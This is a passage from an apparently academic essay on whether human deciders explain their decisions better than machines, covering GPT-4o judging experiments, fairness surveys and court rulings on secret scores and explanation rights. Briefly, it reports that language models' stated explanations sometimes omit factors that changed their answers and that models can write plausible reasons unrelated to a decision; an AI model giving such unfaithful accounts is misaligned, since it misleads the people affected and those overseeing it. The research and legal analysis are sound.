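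The American judges cited precedents that seem to have had little influence on them, while the Chinese judges left out precedents that had a good deal of influence. Judges in both countries gave the kind of reasons their courts accept. This is a problem for anyone who wants human decisionmakers because they explain themselves, since an institution that demands reasons also determines which ones people will give.

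### The same case before a language model

Spamann and Klöhn (2023), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the case to 91 students at elite American law schools. The students followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, the reverse of what the judges had done. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, ran the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy for the defendant had no effect.

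Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary drafted by Anthropic's Claude and lightly edited by Posner and Saran, GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts but dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

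On the two factors in this experiment, GPT-4o explained its decisions better than the judges did. It treated the defendant's attitude as irrelevant in both its reasons and its rulings, whereas the American judges left it out of their reasons but ruled as if it mattered. This is a narrow success, because in other experiments language models' explanations have omitted factors that changed their answers. The real case may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, and the experiment didn't test other facts that might have changed its rulings.

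Posner and Saran don't think GPT-4o was the better judge. They suggest that experienced judges depart from formal rules because they have learned when the rules would produce injustice. If so, sympathy might be a proper reason for a ruling. But a judge who thought so could have given sympathy as a reason, and none did. So even if the suggestion justifies the judges' rulings, it doesn't justify the explanations they gave.

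Posner returned to the subject in an April 2026 lecture. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a further experiment on which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner still doubts that an AI's stated reasons motivate its decisions. Models learn from judicial opinions, which give the "official story" of how judges decide and leave out much of what motivates them.

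Posner would rather keep people in charge, and in a close case would want "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". But if the human hides the coin flip, as Judge Mann did, the losing party can't argue about it.

### Whether writing reasons changes decisions

Even an inaccurate explanation could be worth demanding if having to write it improved decisions. All the judges in these experiments had to write reasons, so the experiments can't show how they would have ruled without that requirement. Zhuang Liu tested the requirement's effect in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018) and reported that Chinese judges were less influenced by legally irrelevant information when they had to write reasons.

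It seems to matter a great deal when people settle on their reasons. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to choose between a man and a woman for police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated. When the man was streetwise, people tended to say the job called for street experience, and when he was educated, they gave more weight to education. Each evaluator could give a sensible reason for preferring the man. In a further experiment, people had to commit to the criteria before they learned who the candidates were, and the discrimination disappeared.

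Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock came to a similar conclusion in a 1999 review of research on accountability. People think more carefully if they learn before deciding that they will have to justify themselves, and if they don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who learn this afterwards mostly look for ways to defend what they have done. A loan officer might therefore decide more carefully if she had to write down the grounds for refusal before opening a file, but not if she only had to fill in a form afterwards.

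Giving reasons can also make a decision worse. In 1991, Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams agreed fairly well with the experts' (a correlation of 0.55). The ratings of those who first had to list reasons for liking or disliking each jam hardly agreed at all (0.11), apparently because these students concentrated on qualities that were easy to put into words. Sentencing is very different from tasting jam, since people probably shouldn't base a sentence on considerations they can't put into words. But the experiment does show that giving reasons can change a person's judgment, even when the person would not otherwise have relied on those reasons.

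### The dispute over a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand transparent machines hold them to a standard that humans don't meet. Human deciders rely on hunches and first impressions, often mistake their own motives, and invent respectable reasons afterwards. We accept it when they identify the main consideration and defend it in a few sentences. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but think it should require practical reasons of this kind, not an account of the machine's internal workings. They criticise a British parliamentary committee that would have let regulators insist on more transparent AI in fields such as law and finance, even if it was less accurate.

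The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes a similar comparison and cites Johansson's experiment with the photographs. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, quotes Buckner's conclusion that "unbiased assessments would score humans similarly" to neural networks for transparency. Bartosz Brożek and colleagues take a related view of automated legal decisions in *The black box problem revisited* (2024). They hold that the real problems are that machines can decide in strange ways and behave unpredictably, not that they are opaque.

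These arguments pose a dilemma for the argument from explanation. Premise 1 is too strong if a practical justification is enough, but if people are owed the operative reasons, premise 3 is doubtful because human deciders often fail to give them. Defenders need to show that humans do better than machines in a way that matters to the person affected.

One reply is Jocelyn Maclure's argument, which Peters discusses, that judges and officials work within institutional norms and checks that make up for the weaknesses of individual minds. The judges in the experiments had few of these checks, because they decided without a hearing or colleagues to argue with. But courts could put a machine's opinion through many of the same checks, and the Chinese results show that institutional norms sometimes hide the actual reasons for a decision.

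In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh openly defend a double standard. They describe two kinds of situation in which machines should be more transparent than people, using automated transport as an example. After a self-driving car crashes, engineers can't prevent the next crash with the kind of explanation a human driver might give, such as "it didn't see the cyclist". They need to know what failed inside the system. This is a good reason to require more transparency from machines, but the extra detail mainly helps the people who repair and regulate them. Someone whose application was refused could get what she needs from a less detailed explanation.

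In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi object to defending machines by listing human failings, as though machines decided in the same way as people but without the bias. They argue that machines decide in a fundamentally different way and rely too heavily on what can be measured, while decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms can't yet handle. If they are right, human decisions may be worth keeping even when people explain them badly. But that would not support the argument from explanation, which depends on how people explain their decisions rather than how they make them.

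### Being bound by a stated reason

Peters's reply is the most relevant to premise 3. When someone gives a reason for a decision, she describes what went on in her mind and also commits to thinking and acting in line with that reason. Other people will criticise her if she doesn't. Philosophers call this mindshaping.

Suppose a recruiter rejects a candidate because she dislikes his accent, but says that he lacked experience. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the following week, colleagues who heard her explanation will accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, she starts paying attention to experience, and the reason she gave becomes one she acts on. Her explanation, though false when she gave it, is then a fairly good guide to her later decisions.

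A post-hoc explanation program cannot influence the model it explains in this way. In Peters's example, an opaque model predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the program attributes the prediction to age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. Peters thinks this difference makes human explanations more transparent in some but not all cases, and acknowledges that nobody has tested which kind of explanation better predicts later decisions.

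The experiments partly support Peters. People who had been tricked into defending a photograph they hadn't picked tended to choose it when researchers showed them the same faces again. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues misled people about which political position they had taken on a policy. Many accepted the false position and explained why they held it. The change in opinion was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

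But these people stuck to a choice, and Peters's argument requires people to stick to a reason. Someone who said they chose a photograph for the earrings may choose it again without caring about earrings in other photographs. The recruiter has to apply her stated reason to new candidates, which is a harder test. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants did hold to criteria they had adopted in advance, but when people could choose their criteria after seeing the candidates, they shifted them to suit the man. This suggests that people stick more firmly to a reason if they state it before they know whom it will favour, whereas a refusal letter is always written afterwards.

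People seldom accuse each other of inconsistency, and Peters also infers from this that they mostly act on the reasons they give. That is weak evidence where decisions are private. A refused applicant never sees the files of those who got loans, so she can't tell that the officer ignored the same fault in someone else. Even the judges' written opinions gave no hint of the pattern, which Spamann and Klöhn found only by assigning defendants at random.

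Peters suggests that an intuition an expert can't explain may come from reasons the expert learned consciously and has since forgotten, just as a practised mathematician may skip steps without remembering why they are safe. An opaque human judgment would then have a respectable origin that a machine's correlations lack. Peters admits that people can absorb prejudices in the same way. The comparison of judges with students shows how hard it is to tell which has happened. A legally irrelevant fact influenced the judges but not the less experienced students, which Posner and Saran see as wisdom and Spamann and Klöhn call bias.

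Even when a recruiter's stated reason binds her later decisions, the rejected candidate who first heard it still has a false account of why he lost the job. Mindshaping fits Schauer's idea of a reason as a commitment better than it fits the demand for an aligned explanation. It gives future candidates some protection, but only if someone remembers what the recruiter said and compares it with what she does next.

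A bank could create much of this commitment without a human decisionmaker. It could record the reasons it gives in its letters, provide them to a language model with each new application, and test whether the model applies them. This would work only if someone at the bank wanted to find the inconsistencies, just as someone has to hold the recruiter to what she said.

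## What people want from an explanation

People often misreport the reasons for their decisions, yet those who read about legal decisions tend to rate human ones as fairer than machine ones. According to the argument from explanation, this may be because machines leave people without an explanation. If so, the preference for humans should shrink when a machine's decision becomes easier to understand.

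### Judges who follow a flowchart

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested this in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* with short fictional cases. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one of three stories about a man named John Smith, who lost in all of them. In one, he failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera. In another, he had to wait in jail for his trial after police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he got the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller had a fatal heart attack while he was robbing her.

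The researchers randomly varied whether the decider was a human or an algorithm, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. At the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered. When the decision was not interpretable, participants read that nobody could describe in simple terms how the decider had reached it, even if the decider was human. All participants then rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7. In March 2021, the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people.

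| Change to the story | Effect in the first study | Effect in the second study |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision is interpretable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People valued being able to follow a decision about as much when the judge was human as when it was a machine. Interpretability therefore raised both ratings and changed the gap between them little. In the second study, humans were rated about 0.54 points higher than machines when the decisions were uninterpretable and 0.62 points higher when they were interpretable, and this change in the gap could easily be due to chance. This counts against the idea that people prefer human judges because machines are harder to follow.

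Chen and colleagues suggest that machine judges could make up for their lower ratings by offering a hearing and an interpretable decision. In the bail study, people rated an algorithm that offered both about as highly as a human who offered neither. Many human proceedings offer neither, but a human judge who offered both would still be rated higher than the algorithm.

The researchers also estimated what explained the gap in the bail study. They attributed 29 percent of it to a belief that the algorithm was less accurate and 27 percent to a belief that it was less thorough. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and doubts about whether John felt able to make his case accounted for only 2 percent. Participants had read that both deciders predicted risk very accurately, but many apparently didn't believe this about the algorithm. These percentages depend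 on an assumption nobody can check, that no other attitude influenced both these beliefs and the judgments of fairness. Someone who simply dislikes machine judges, for example, might rate them as both unfair and inaccurate.

### Reasons in a refusal letter

In the stories, John could in principle have traced an interpretable decision, but he never learned which factor had counted against him. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) gave people actual reasons. They showed 4,250 people in Germany official decisions about an asylum seeker who wanted to live near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student who had applied for a master's degree. About half the participants saw letters signed by an official, and the rest saw letters saying the decision was fully automated.

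Some letters gave no reason, and the others gave one of four kinds. The examples here are from the daycare case, and the effects are averages across all three cases on a seven-point fairness scale.

| Reason in the letter | Effect if a human decided | Effect if a machine decided |
|---|---|---|
| The office followed "the applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| Places depend on capacity, distance from home and starting date | +0.34 | +0.48 |
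| The same criteria, and the mother would have had an offer if she had considered centres further away | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The same criteria, and the centres she chose are full | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Letters that gave reasons about the individual case helped machines more than humans, cutting the human advantage to about 0.2 points, from roughly half a point or more with the other letters. A missing explanation therefore seems to account for part of the preference for humans, at least in decisions like these. The American study may have found no such effect because people care more about learning why they lost than about whether someone could retrace the steps of the decision. But the studies also differed in country and kind of decision, so this is only a guess.

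The first row of the table is troubling because the sentence made the decision seem fairer without telling the mother anything, since every office has to follow the applicable regulations. In the university case, a human's empty reason made the decision seem as fair as a human's individual reasons did.

Ellen Langer and colleagues found something similar in 1978, when they had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. About 60 percent of people agreed when the person gave no reason, and 93 percent agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies". The empty reason stopped helping when the person had a larger stack to copy. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in a program that recommended food. The participants seemed to trust it about as much with empty explanations as with real ones, though there were only 30 of them.

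Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing an explanation was available made people feel that they understood an algorithm. This feeling can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A bank might therefore gain some trust from a link labelled "Why was I refused?" even if hardly anyone clicked on it.

### The illusion of understanding human deciders

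People can also feel they understand a human decision that nobody has explained to them. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm assesses a prisoner's risk of reoffending. Ratings averaged 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Other participants, who first had to explain the process in detail and mark where they got stuck, gave much lower and almost equal ratings, averaging 3.22 for the judge and 3.03 for the algorithm.

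The researchers found the same pattern for radiologists who read scans, and a weaker version for recruiters who watch video interviews. About 400 people took part in each of the three experiments. Trying to explain the recruiter's method also sharply reduced people's confidence, but they still felt they understood the recruiter better than the algorithm.

Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human makes it in much the same way. In a further experiment, people's sense of how they would judge a prisoner's risk correlated more strongly with how well they thought they understood the judge (0.76) than with how well they thought they understood the algorithm (0.48). Telling people that the task was very hard for ordinary people reduced the illusion of understanding for the judge but not for the algorithm. Asking people to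 list how they differed from a radiologist also weakened the illusion.

In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found the same illusion about doctors in experiments with 2,699 people. They conclude that people resist medical AI partly because they find algorithms hard to understand and partly because they wrongly think they understand how doctors decide.

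This may explain why people rarely complain that human decisions are opaque. In the vignettes, participants rated human judges lower when told that nobody could describe the judge's process, but outside an experiment nobody tells people this. A loan applicant may accept a bank manager's unexplained refusal because she thinks she can guess the reason.

Her confidence is poor evidence for premise 3, that humans can give aligned explanations, but the illusion doesn't refute the premise. The participants were guessing how judges in general assess risk, and no judge had explained anything to them. A judge might still be able to explain a particular ruling accurately.

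### What explanations are for

In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) asked people what they wanted explanations for. In late 2019 they held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The groups discussed AI systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and recognising faces for the police. For each task they had to choose among systems that were 75, 85 or 95 percent accurate, and the most accurate always offered the least explanation or the fewest ways to challenge it.

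Many participants wanted an explanation so that they could contest a decision or do better next time. Some wanted to expose discrimination, and others saw an explanation as a mark of respect. Philosophers and lawyers give similar reasons for owing people an explanation. A few participants had a different concern, which those reasons leave out. They worried that doctors would stop learning about strokes if a machine made the diagnosis without an explanation.

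The same people thought many decisions needed no explanation. Someone photographed running a red light already knows the reason for the fine. Others said that they wouldn't understand the explanation, that tests had already shown the system was reliable, or that they wouldn't ask a human to explain either. A Finnish participant said of the stroke system that a good explanation is little consolation "if you're already in a casket".

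Participants disagreed about whether an appeal could replace an explanation. One American would accept an unexplained credit score if it was the most accurate one and they could discuss it with someone afterwards. Another answered, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Both treated the explanation mainly as a means to a better result, which fits the view that institutions could sometimes serve the same purpose in other ways.

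Some of what people wanted from a human decider had nothing to do with explanation. Woodruff and colleagues use "negotiability" to mean the chance to ask for an exception even when the decision is correct under the rules. One participant gave the example of a child who falls out of a tree, leaving the family with medical bills that upset its finances. Another had called a credit card company twice in one day, got two different answers, and saw the inconsistency as a second chance. A few preferred a less accurate police system because they thought a court would trust it less.

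Being able to negotiate a decision helps the person who gets an exception, but an applicant who argues less well may lose out. It also conflicts with the idea that a stated reason commits the decisionmaker to treating similar cases alike. Even a machine that explained itself perfectly would not allow negotiation unless its developers had provided for exceptions.

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared four styles of explanation. One listed how much each input counted for or against the person, and another stated what change would have reversed the decision. A third described a similar past customer, and the fourth gave statistics for people of the same age, sex or occupation. In the laboratory, 19 people in a British city thought aloud as they read about computers that refused loans and promotions, raised insurance premiums, froze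 bank accounts and moved airline passengers to other flights.

Participants liked explanations that the affected person could act on. One approved of telling a man that £2,000 more income would have got him the loan, because the bank should "reject him, but give him alternatives". Another saw no use in learning that 1.5 percent of women had their accounts frozen. Knowing the inputs also gave people something to dispute. One participant agreed that existing debts were relevant to a loan but thought the computer had given them too much weight.

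Other objections would remain after any explanation. Some participants thought it wrong to judge a person by what similar people had done, and one of them made the complaint quoted in the study's title. A fuller explanation of the statistics would only confirm their objection.

Binns and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 325 and 65 people, and found that the style of explanation mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles. When each person saw only one, differences between the cases masked any effect. They suggest there may be no best style. Their larger experiment had only 65 people in each group, compared with more than 400 in the German one, so it could have missed moderate effects. Still, seeing only one style is closer to the situation of a refused applicant, who usually gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with.

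### Fairness ratings and what people are owed

Adding a human to an algorithmic decision can make it seem fairer even if the human explains nothing, which suggests that a missing explanation isn't the main problem. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. When a human considered an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, people rated the decision as fair as a purely human one, even if the human barely reviewed the recommendation. The gap in perceived fairness between algorithmic and human decisions closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

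Someone who barely looks at a recommendation can't explain it any better than the defendant can. Researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed system look legitimate.

Experiments like these are a good way to show what makes a procedure seem fair, because the researchers vary one feature at random and keep the rest of the story the same. Perceived fairness matters in practice because people are more willing to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair. Workshops and interviews can uncover interests that theorists have overlooked, such as negotiability. They also bear on Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation, which requires that an interest in having explanations be widespread. However, 60 people are too few to show how widespread that interest is.

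Neither method can establish what people are owed. If a survey found that people rated women's rulings as less fair than men's, no litigant would gain a right to a male judge. The mother who is satisfied with "the applicable regulations" may still be owed the real reason, because she is satisfied partly through not knowing what the letter leaves out. The participants were also reading about strangers and had nothing at stake. One person in the British workshop observed that a company would want its hiring system to be accurate, while an applicant would want an explanation, so people's answers may depend on whose position they imagine being in.

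Perceived fairness is an especially poor guide to whether people are owed an aligned explanation, because a false reason can look exactly like a true one. Binns and colleagues deliberately set aside whether their explanations were faithful to a model, and nobody who read the German letters could check whether the stated reasons had actually produced the decision.

Language models make this problem more pressing. The 2019 workshops and the first experiments on robot judges took place before most people had talked to one. Workshop participants described AI as rigid and able to think only in black and white, but a fluent conversation about someone's medical bills might change that impression. A language model can also write the kind of individual reasons that made automated decisions seem much fairer in Germany. It can do this for every applicant at little cost, even if the reasons had nothing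 to do with the decision.

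## How courts and laws treat decisions that cannot be explained

An applicant who is refused a loan usually can't check whether the reasons in the refusal letter are the real ones, but a court can order the lender to open its files. Judges and legislators can respond to an opaque decision by forbidding it, making the decider disclose more, or requiring a person to take part. The argument from explanation supports the last option. Most court cases so far concern secrecy, which disclosure would fix, and judges have disagreed about whether involving a person makes up for the secrecy.

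### A secret score at sentencing

The best-known American ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a program whose developer keeps its method secret. All three scores, each on a scale of one to ten, showed a high risk of reoffending. The report included a warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be.

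The judge told Loomis that the assessment identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't test the score's accuracy without knowing how the program weighed each factor. He relied partly on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a death sentence because the judge had used information the defence never saw. The Wisconsin court found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his twelve arrests. He could have corrected a wrong answer or argued that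 other facts showed the score was mistaken.

This addresses the complaint that the judge had information Loomis lacked, but not the complaint that neither of them knew how the answers became a score. The same ignorance affected his objection to the program's use of gender. Loomis believed the program treated gender as a cause of crime, while the state believed it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court accepted the use of gender because it made the predictions more accurate, and added that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on gender. A defendant can hardly prove this when nobody in the courtroom knows how gender affected the score.

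The court allowed judges to keep considering COMPAS scores, with conditions. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can safely stay in the community. Judges must also state other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report with a score must carry written warnings, including that the developer has withheld its method, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies suggest they may rate minority offenders as high-risk too often.

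The court therefore treated the program's opacity as a defect that a human judge can remedy by giving reasons that would justify the sentence without the score. Loomis lost because his judge had done this. At a later hearing, the judge said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given it "little or no weight".

There is little point in showing judges a score unless it sometimes changes a sentence, and when it does, an explanation built from the other factors leaves out a reason that affected the outcome. The judge's assurance is also weak evidence of what happened, since he had originally listed the scores among his reasons for refusing probation. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment similarly did not mention the defendant's character, although it seems to have influenced them.

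Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack clarified that judges may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it. The distinction is hard to apply, because a judge who considers a score along with other factors must give it some weight. Justice Shirley Abrahamson worried about how little her own court understood about COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked, and "few answers were available". They had also refused a brief from the developer, over her objection. Abrahamson would require judges to discuss on the record the strengths, weaknesses and relevance of any such tool. A defendant would then know why the judge trusted the tool, but still not why it rated him as dangerous.

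The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the Wisconsin court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas was much less willing to let a human decisionmaker make up for a secret score. From 2011 to 2015, Houston's schools rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compared their pupils' progress in standardised tests with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software that it kept secret from both the teachers and the school district.

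Each teacher's index was SAS's raw score divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A teacher whose index was below −2 fell into the lowest of five bands. The teachers' expert said that −2.01 and −1.99 were not meaningfully different, but they put teachers in different bands. The district made poor value-added results a reason for not renewing a contract and aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

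These teachers already had access to human decisionmakers. Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal could bring a representative to a hearing, question witnesses, present evidence and address the school board before it decided. The district argued that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer could disregard. The judge, Stephen Smith, replied that it "beggars belief" that an officer would do so, given the district's stated policy of removing teachers with low scores.

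The Constitution required the district to give its reasons in enough detail for a teacher to show any error in them. Smith relied on an earlier case, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory reported traces of cocaine in their urine. They could question the laboratory's director but couldn't have the samples retested, because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court overturned the dismissals.

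Smith thought the Houston teachers were in the same position. They received a general description of the method and a list of their pupils, but the district admitted that the teachers couldn't recalculate their scores from these. Their expert had failed to do so even with far greater access to the code. The district didn't check the scores either. It wouldn't promptly correct a score it knew was wrong, because SAS would have had to rerun the whole analysis, which would have cost money and could have changed every other teacher's score.

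Smith wrote that when an agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the right remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", and he did not order SAS to reveal its software. Under this remedy, an agency may have to stop using a score that it can't let people check, no matter how many humans take part in the final decision.

The ruling has limited authority as precedent because it only rejected the district's request to dismiss the claim before trial. The parties settled that October. According to the union's announcement, reprinted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to fire teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't independently test or challenge. The district also paid $237,000 towards the legal costs, according to the national teachers' union, the AFT.

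Smith was also asking for something narrower than an explanation. He counted a score as accurate if SAS's software had calculated it correctly from the right data. The teachers lost their separate claim that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The Houston ruling helps people against secrecy but does little for them when a system is inscrutable. A public lender, for example, would seem to satisfy Smith by releasing all of a neural network's code, weights and data, even though the network would still be inscrutable.

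### What an explanation must contain

European courts have come closer to addressing decisions that cannot be explained. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 15 guarantees information about the logic involved "at least in those cases". A company could therefore hope to avoid both articles by leaving the final decision to someone else.

After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked the German credit agency SCHUFA for the data it held about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

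The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) rejected this defence in its first interpretation of Article 22. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The EU court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would not have owed the woman an explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have given her one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

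The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The ruling makes it harder for a bank to avoid the law by having someone sign off on whatever result the score produces. National courts still have to decide how much a lender can rely on a score before it counts as drawing on it "strongly".

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court considered what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency replied that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her indicated that her credit was very good, which could not explain the refusal.

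An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told CK enough, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. A second court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave each fact about her, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. The expert also said the agency should supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check whether its account was true. The Austrian judges thought that without a way to check, a company could send false information.

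The Court of Justice held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The agency had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a full list of the steps in the calculation would be enough. The agency could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. If it wanted to protect a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much CK could see. The ruling also prevents Austria from exempting trade secrets automatically.

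The words "actually applied" matter for the argument from explanation because they require the reasons that produced the decision. A bank that refused an applicant because of her addresses couldn't meet this standard with a well-argued letter about her income. The court required the explanation because CK needed it to contest the decision.

But the court also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different data would have changed the result. A lender could then truthfully mention the applicant's income and leave out what time she applied. National courts will have to decide whether such a selective answer describes the principles "actually applied".

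The Houston ruling protects people's ability to check a score, whereas the Austrian ruling protects their ability to understand how it was produced. A formula that an expert can run would help a teacher prove a mistake, but it would be too complex to count as an explanation for CK. A plain summary might satisfy the Court of Justice but would not allow anyone to recalculate a score. The court's procedure for trade secrets partly makes up for this, because a judge can examine information that the customer can't see.

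The Court of Justice did not say what should happen if a company cannot explain intelligibly how its model reaches decisions. Since complexity is no excuse, the company would apparently be breaking the law by using that model for such decisions. It could comply by choosing a model it can explain, so the ruling gives CK no claim to a human decisionmaker on this ground.

### Laws that ban, permit or add a person

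Legislators have combined explanation and human involvement in several ways. The newest example is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers significant decisions in areas such as lending, jobs, housing and public benefits.

| Law | What the person can learn | What a human must do |
|---|---|---|
| French law of 1978 | The information and reasoning behind an automated result used against her | Make court decisions that assess conduct without basing them on automated profiling; elsewhere, avoid relying on it alone |
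| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision | Intervene on request, where a contract or her consent permits the automated decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing under this article |
| EU consumer credit directive of 2023 | How the automated assessment works and how it affected the decision | Explain the assessment, hear her views and review the decision on request |
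| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Information about the decision | Intervene on request |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | What was decided, the system's role and, on request, the kinds and sources of data | Review and reconsider the decision on request, if commercially reasonable |

The French law barred judges from basing an assessment of someone's conduct on an automated profile, however well the profile could be explained. This ban fits the view that judging is a human responsibility better than it fits the argument from explanation. A separate article gave people the right to learn and contest the reasoning behind automated results.

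France later provided the clearest example of a rule against opaque machines. In 2018 its Constitutional Council approved wider use of fully automated decisions by government agencies, provided that the agency could explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how the program had handled her case. The council concluded that agencies may not base such decisions solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the agency's control and approval. An agency can still leave the decision to a program with fixed rules that its staff understand.

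The GDPR links the right to human intervention and the right to an explanation in a way that can work against the applicant. Companies may automate a significant decision if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. But the GDPR guarantees human intervention and an explanation of the logic only for decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer seriously reconsiders every score before deciding, the bank may no longer have to explain how the model works. This rule seems to rest on the same assumption as the argument from explanation, that an explanation is less necessary when a human decides.

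Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this problem because it also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. It applies to most uses the Act classes as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring. However, it requires an account of the system's role in the decision, which a bank could perhaps give without explaining why the system produced its output. The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, so people can probably make little use of Article 86 before then.

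The consumer credit directive, which EU countries had to apply from November 20, 2026, comes closest to the argument from explanation. It defines human intervention as including a clear explanation of the automated assessment, so a lender that provides a human reviewer must also provide the explanation. But an employee can explain the logic of the assessment only if the lender's model is interpretable. A lender using an uninterpretable neural network would have to replace it with a more interpretable model, because assigning more staff would not help.

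Article 22 may become more permissive. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. People could still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

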